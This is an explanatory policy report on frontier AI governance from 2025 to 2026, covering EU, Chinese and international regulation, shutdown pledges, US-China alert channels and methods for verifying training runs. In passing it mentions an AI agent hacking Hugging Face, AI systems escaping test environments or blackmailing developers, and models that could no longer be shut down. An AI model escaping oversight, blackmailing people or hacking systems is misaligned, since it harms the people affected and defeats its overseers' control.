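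Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the code. xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the initial list. Meta must still comply with the Act, which makes the arrangement stronger than the pledges companies made in Seoul.

The drafters finished the code in July 2025, more than two months late and three weeks before the duties began. The code requires outside evaluators for the riskiest models, but a company can go without them if it looks early enough and finds none who are qualified, or if it can show that the model is similar to one already judged safe. Few groups can test a frontier model, so the first exception could matter a good deal. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

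For the first year, the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models, and it said it would treat signatories that were still putting the code into practice as acting in good faith. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to impose fines, demand access to a model and order a model's withdrawal, so it has held these powers for about four months. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. The proposal did not change the start date for frontier models' safety duties, but it showed how readily a deadline can move once companies and governments complain that they aren't ready.

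### China's plan

China has regulated public chatbots since 2023. Providers must register their models and pass a security assessment, which deals largely with the content a model may generate. On 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng.

A life-cycle standard could cover risks that a check before public release misses, such as theft of a model's parameters during training or an accident when a company uses a model internally. Whether it does depends on details the announcement left open. If the standard measures what is easy to count, as the existing quotas for refused questions do, it may improve test scores more than safety.

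### How far each rule has got

| | Adopted | Followed | Changed behaviour | Reduced harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal review | Yes, by August 2026 | Outsiders cannot check | Yes, for at least two developers | Unknown |
| California | Yes | Partly visible, with one public dispute | Probably a little | Unknown |
| New York and Illinois | Passed, in force from January 2027 | Too early | Too early | Too early |
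| EU Act and code | Yes, though Meta rejected the code | Mainly visible to the AI Office | Some new paperwork, the rest unclear | Unknown |
| China's life-cycle standards | Announced | Too early | Too early | Too early |

Intervention by American officials is the least formal arrangement, and it has the clearest effect on developers' behaviour. It led Anthropic to retrain a filter and OpenAI to delay a launch, both on known dates. The effects of SB 53 are much harder to identify. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks before the law took effect, so a new framework in 2026 might have been published without it.

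This does not make discretion the better design. The June controls changed what two companies did in one month, while a disclosure law is supposed to work slowly, by making it harder for companies to hide problems or quietly abandon promises. The benefit of the federal action is also uncertain. If Anthropic's tests were right, attackers could get whatever they lost from other models. Meanwhile, even the most trusted defenders went without Mythos 5, the strongest tool available, for two weeks.

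Researchers will struggle to do better than this kind of comparison, because the same few companies sell in California, New York and Europe, leaving no group of similar developers outside the rules, and several of the rules arrived within months of each other. California offers one modest test. From January 2027 the state must publish an annual summary of the incidents that developers report. If the same companies report many more serious incidents once New York's shorter deadline applies and Illinois's auditors start work, either AI has become more dangerous or the earlier reports were incomplete.

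## International coordination on frontier AI since 2023

National regulators have no authority over a model that a company abroad is training. Governments first met to discuss this problem in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They took on no obligations, but two projects connected with the meeting have continued: a scientific assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio and a group of government institutes that test AI models.

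Later summits grew larger and paid less attention to catastrophic risks. In Seoul in May 2024, companies pledged to publish safety frameworks and governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes. In Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". China and India signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain did not. Indian officials expected 250,000 people at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted that such a crowded event would probably not produce a meaningful agreement on international governance, and the resulting declaration was voluntary.

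### Institutes that compare their tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States; China was not a member.

The members have run at least three joint exercises. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1, covering its general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the second, in which members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Swahili and Telugu, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards.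 The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm. The reliability of the AI program that graded the answers also varied, so scores may not be comparable across languages.

The third exercise tested AI agents on fraud, hacking and leaking sensitive information. The participants said they were more interested in how to run such tests than in how the models scored. The United States had helped lead the first exercise but was not named as a participant in the second or third.

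This modest work is necessary because, if a treaty limited a dangerous ability, inspectors from two countries would have to get the same result from the same model. The exercises show that they might not, even with models anyone can download. The exercises did not test whether members could jointly examine an unreleased frontier model, which such a treaty would require.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, with a mandate to be industry's main contact in government. The international network of AI safety institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

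Ministers changed the mandates openly, which is closer to conversion than to drift. The names are a poor guide to what the institutes do. In 2026 the British institute ran the test in which Mythos 5 attacked real people and organisations, and the American one examined Fable's filters and GPT-5.6. Dropping the word "safety" may have helped the American institute survive a change of government. But the network's new name suggests a narrower purpose. The network can help members measure a model's abilities, but no international body is responsible for deciding which results are too dangerous.

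### The United Nations and the red lines

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies to deal with non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence each year but do not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and civil society groups discuss what to do. The United States opposed the panel's appointment in February 2026.

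The UN dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with 170 countries taking part. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, complain that scientists and diplomats still have no structured way to talk to one another. They want a formal channel between the two groups before next May, a common safety baseline built from existing frameworks, and a trust fund so that poorer countries can attend. They call these "no regret" steps, but the baseline, which would draw on the Seoul pledges among other texts, carries some risk because a weak standard could be hard to replace once adopted.

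Campaigners wanted much more. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on binding "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, with an independent body to enforce them. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reported a year later that no such agreement existed. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had just renewed the demand, saying that an AI system that escapes its test environment or blackmails its developers is too powerful. The European Union bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, but these bans do not limit what a system is able to do. None of the declarations governments signed that autumn contains a binding red line, and the deadline is now less than four weeks away.

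### The pledges of autumn 2026

At the UN General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the president of Finland published. They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

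The power to call a meeting would help states coordinate by giving them a reason to act at the same time. But someone would first have to set the thresholds and determine when a model had crossed one. The leaders proposed no penalties, and exploring an institution does not commit anyone to founding it.

Two days later, AI executives and scientists spoke at a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep those systems aligned, monitored and safe. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed ways for states to verify one another's commitments. The existing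 treaty already bans biological weapons but lacks verification, so a ban on using AI to develop them would add little without it.

Clément Delangue leads Hugging Face, the company that an OpenAI agent hacked in July. He wanted developers to share full records of what their agents do. He also favoured open-source models as a way to spread power, which is hard to combine with strict control of dangerous models. But Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue all asked for better reporting of AI incidents, which is probably the easiest place to start.

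The Paris Declaration of 9 November, also known as the Paris Call, went furthest because companies signed it too. The version published by the Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments and nine companies. Stanciuc (2026) counted six countries and ten companies in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain and leaves out the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

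| | Call for Control, first signatories | Paris Declaration, Dutch list |
|---|---|---|
| United States, China | No | No |
| Britain, France, Japan | No | Yes |
| Germany, Singapore, South Africa | Yes | No |
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | For leaders only | Yes |
| Google, Meta, xAI | For leaders only | No |

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting, but the United States did not sign. Anthropic and OpenAI signed, while Google did not. The two companies' signatures partly make up for the missing American one, since they commit two of the three leading developers to at least a political promise.

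The promise on shutdown is the most specific. Developers agreed to build mechanisms that can stop a model, including during training and internal use, stages at which many safety rules do not yet apply. The promise covers only operations "within their control", which excludes downloaded copies of an open-weight model, and the signatories did not say what would oblige a company to shut a model down.

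The other promises are looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice. Anthropic already gives METR more access than that requires. The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format, which would let outsiders compare models. They also recognised the value of sharing timely information about incidents and agreed to explore whether a new mechanism would help, but they set no deadline for an alert. There are no shared limits on risk, and Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power.

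Poorer countries had different priorities. On 23 November Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. The summit's Call to Action was mainly for investment in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed that countries share regional pools of computer chips.

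These aims can support each other. A country with no computing power cannot check whether a model works safely in its own languages, and access to chips could encourage countries to join an agreement, much as money helped poorer countries join the Montreal Protocol. But countries could also use shared chips to train models, so somebody would have to monitor their use. Guterres can press for the framework as UN chief only until the end of December, when he leaves office (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

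The next opportunity is Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the presidency, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Unlike the Paris group, the G20 includes both the United States and China. But it normally works by consensus, so either country could weaken or block the text. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter. If so, slow G20 negotiations could also delay binding rules in Britain.

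### Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel to warn each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the White House now calls the technology "super intelligence". In November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

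Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump told the regional summit there that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new statement covers far more decisions but is harder to interpret, because even a person who approves a hundred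 targets an hour is involved in those decisions.

The alert channel is the most practical result, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said who will staff it or what will happen after an alert. The US government can also share only what it knows, and state laws normally give developers days to report a serious incident, while an escaped model could cross a border in seconds.

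Each government also has a reason to stay silent. A warning might bring help or prevent a misunderstanding, but it also reveals to a rival that something has gone wrong. The Soviet Union, for example, lied about the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. The channel will probably work best for incidents that the other side would discover anyway, or that neither side could contain alone.

Some Chinese officials may see the danger much as Western safety researchers do. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. If leaders in both countries came to believe this, their situation would be closer to an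 assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma. But publishing an essay takes little sacrifice, and the country that is behind has its own reasons to urge caution on the one ahead. The two countries also continue to compete over chips, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on AI chips among the threats to their improved relationship.

### Checking an AI agreement

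If the two countries agreed not to let companies train models above a certain size without outside tests, each would want to know where the other's chips were, what its large data centres were doing and whether its developers were telling the truth about their training runs.

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a typical training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, would need about 32,000 of them for three months. In a country with three million such chips, inspectors who overlooked just over 1 per cent could miss the whole run. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate of 140,000 would be enough for four such runs at once.

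A treaty could work better than export controls because both governments would have agreed to let chips be counted. Few factories make the best chips, so inspectors could register new chips as they were produced. Nvidia has also built software that can estimate where its newer chips are, though customers choose whether to use it. Chips already sold would be harder to find.

Large data centres are difficult to hide. The research group Epoch AI follows the construction of the biggest American ones with satellite images and public permits, and estimates their power from their cooling equipment. But the images don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors inside the building could look at how the chips are connected and how much data passes between them, since training a large model usually moves much more data between chips than answering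 questions does. A developer could try to evade this by splitting the work between smaller sites.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check developers' claims about training. At regular intervals, the chips record a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters. The developer logs the data and settings used between fingerprints. An inspector picks random stretches of the log, repeats the training for each, and checks whether the result matches the next fingerprint.

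The inspector needs to rerun only a small part of the computation. If 5 per cent of the stretches are false, the chance of catching at least one in 60 random checks is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. If the log has 10,000 equal stretches, those checks repeat only 0.6 per cent of the original computation. However, different chips round numbers slightly differently, so an honest rerun may not match exactly, and a dishonest developer can try to hide false entries within the tolerance that inspectors allow. Megha Srivastava and colleagues showed in 2024 that exact matches were possible across three types of Nvidia chip, but they tested only models of up to 117 million parameters. The method also checks only the runs that a developer has declared, so it depends on the chip count to reveal undeclared ones.

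Verifying a training run by repeating it exposes the developer's data and parameters, which is a serious political obstacle. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), says that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential parameters and training processes. American companies would presumably object to Chinese inspectors too.

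Secure hardware offers one way around this. Both sides put their material into a sealed part of a chip, which runs an agreed test and releases only the result. The nonprofit OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the British institute, using GPT-2, a small model from 2019. But in October 2025 other researchers showed that someone with physical access could use equipment costing less than $1,000 to defeat the protection on widely used processors. Under a treaty, the country being inspected would usually have that access.

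With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can instead show an inspector mathematically that it did a computation correctly, without revealing the underlying data. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues produced such a proof for training a neural network with 10 million parameters, but each training step took about 15 minutes to prove. A model with a trillion parameters is 100,000 times larger and needs a very large number of training steps.

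Researchers have demonstrated many parts of a verification system on a small scale, but no pair of rival states is known to have tried them together on a frontier model. Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could eventually combine six largely independent approaches to verification, so that a cheating state would have to defeat several at once. Many of the tools still had to be built or tested against determined attackers. Three of the approaches could be ready sooner because they rely mainly on people, such as protected whistleblowers. Similar sources helped expose the Soviet biological weapons programme and Iran's secret nuclear programme.

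Even perfect checks on training would miss the gains that developers get by giving a finished model better tools or more time to answer.

### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that better summits will not solve the problem. The United States and China each want an advantage, smaller countries want access to the technology, and companies know far more than regulators. Rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis makes the harm from inaction too great to accept. Their examples are the Chernobyl accident, which led to conventions on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to a new international board and stricter rules for banks.

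They do not recommend simply waiting. Covid-19 was global and urgent, yet it led to few lasting international institutions. Governments disputed where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization was weak. By contrast, the financial crisis hurt all the major powers, experts broadly agreed on what had failed, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority and staff to act.

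An AI crisis might look more like the pandemic. If a hospital system failed after an AI agent broke into it, governments could argue for months about whether the model had acted alone, who had instructed it and which country was responsible. A disaster that hurt only one great power might make its rival more confident.

The paper relies on three main cases, which is thin evidence. Its claim that competition had brought talks to a standstill also needs updating, since the United States and China agreed on their dialogue and alert channel six months later without a catastrophe. They did so after the alarm over Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face, so a near miss may sometimes have some of the same effect as a crisis. But neither country has so far accepted a limit on its own developers, and Wilkinson and colleagues may well be right on that harder question.

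Mengesha and Finlay argue in different ways for building institutions before a disaster. Their case is stronger when the first disaster could be very large. Countries can learn from a bank failure because they survive it, but they might not recover from a pandemic caused by an engineered pathogen or from a model they could no longer shut down.

In practice, the two views lead to many of the same recommendations. Wilkinson and colleagues want draft treaties that states can adopt quickly, noting that an American-led draft amendment on refrigerant gases was ready years before countries agreed to it in 2016. They also want testing institutes to have formal emergency powers, and they want agreed methods for shutting models down. Most of this work can begin without the United States and China settling their differences. The danger is that officials will prepare for the wrong crisis, or that a draft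 written with the leading companies' help will be the only one available when states need one quickly.

Exercises would expose some of these mistakes with little effort. The United States and China could send each other unannounced practice alerts, measure how long each takes to reach someone with the authority to act, and check whether both sides understood it the same way.
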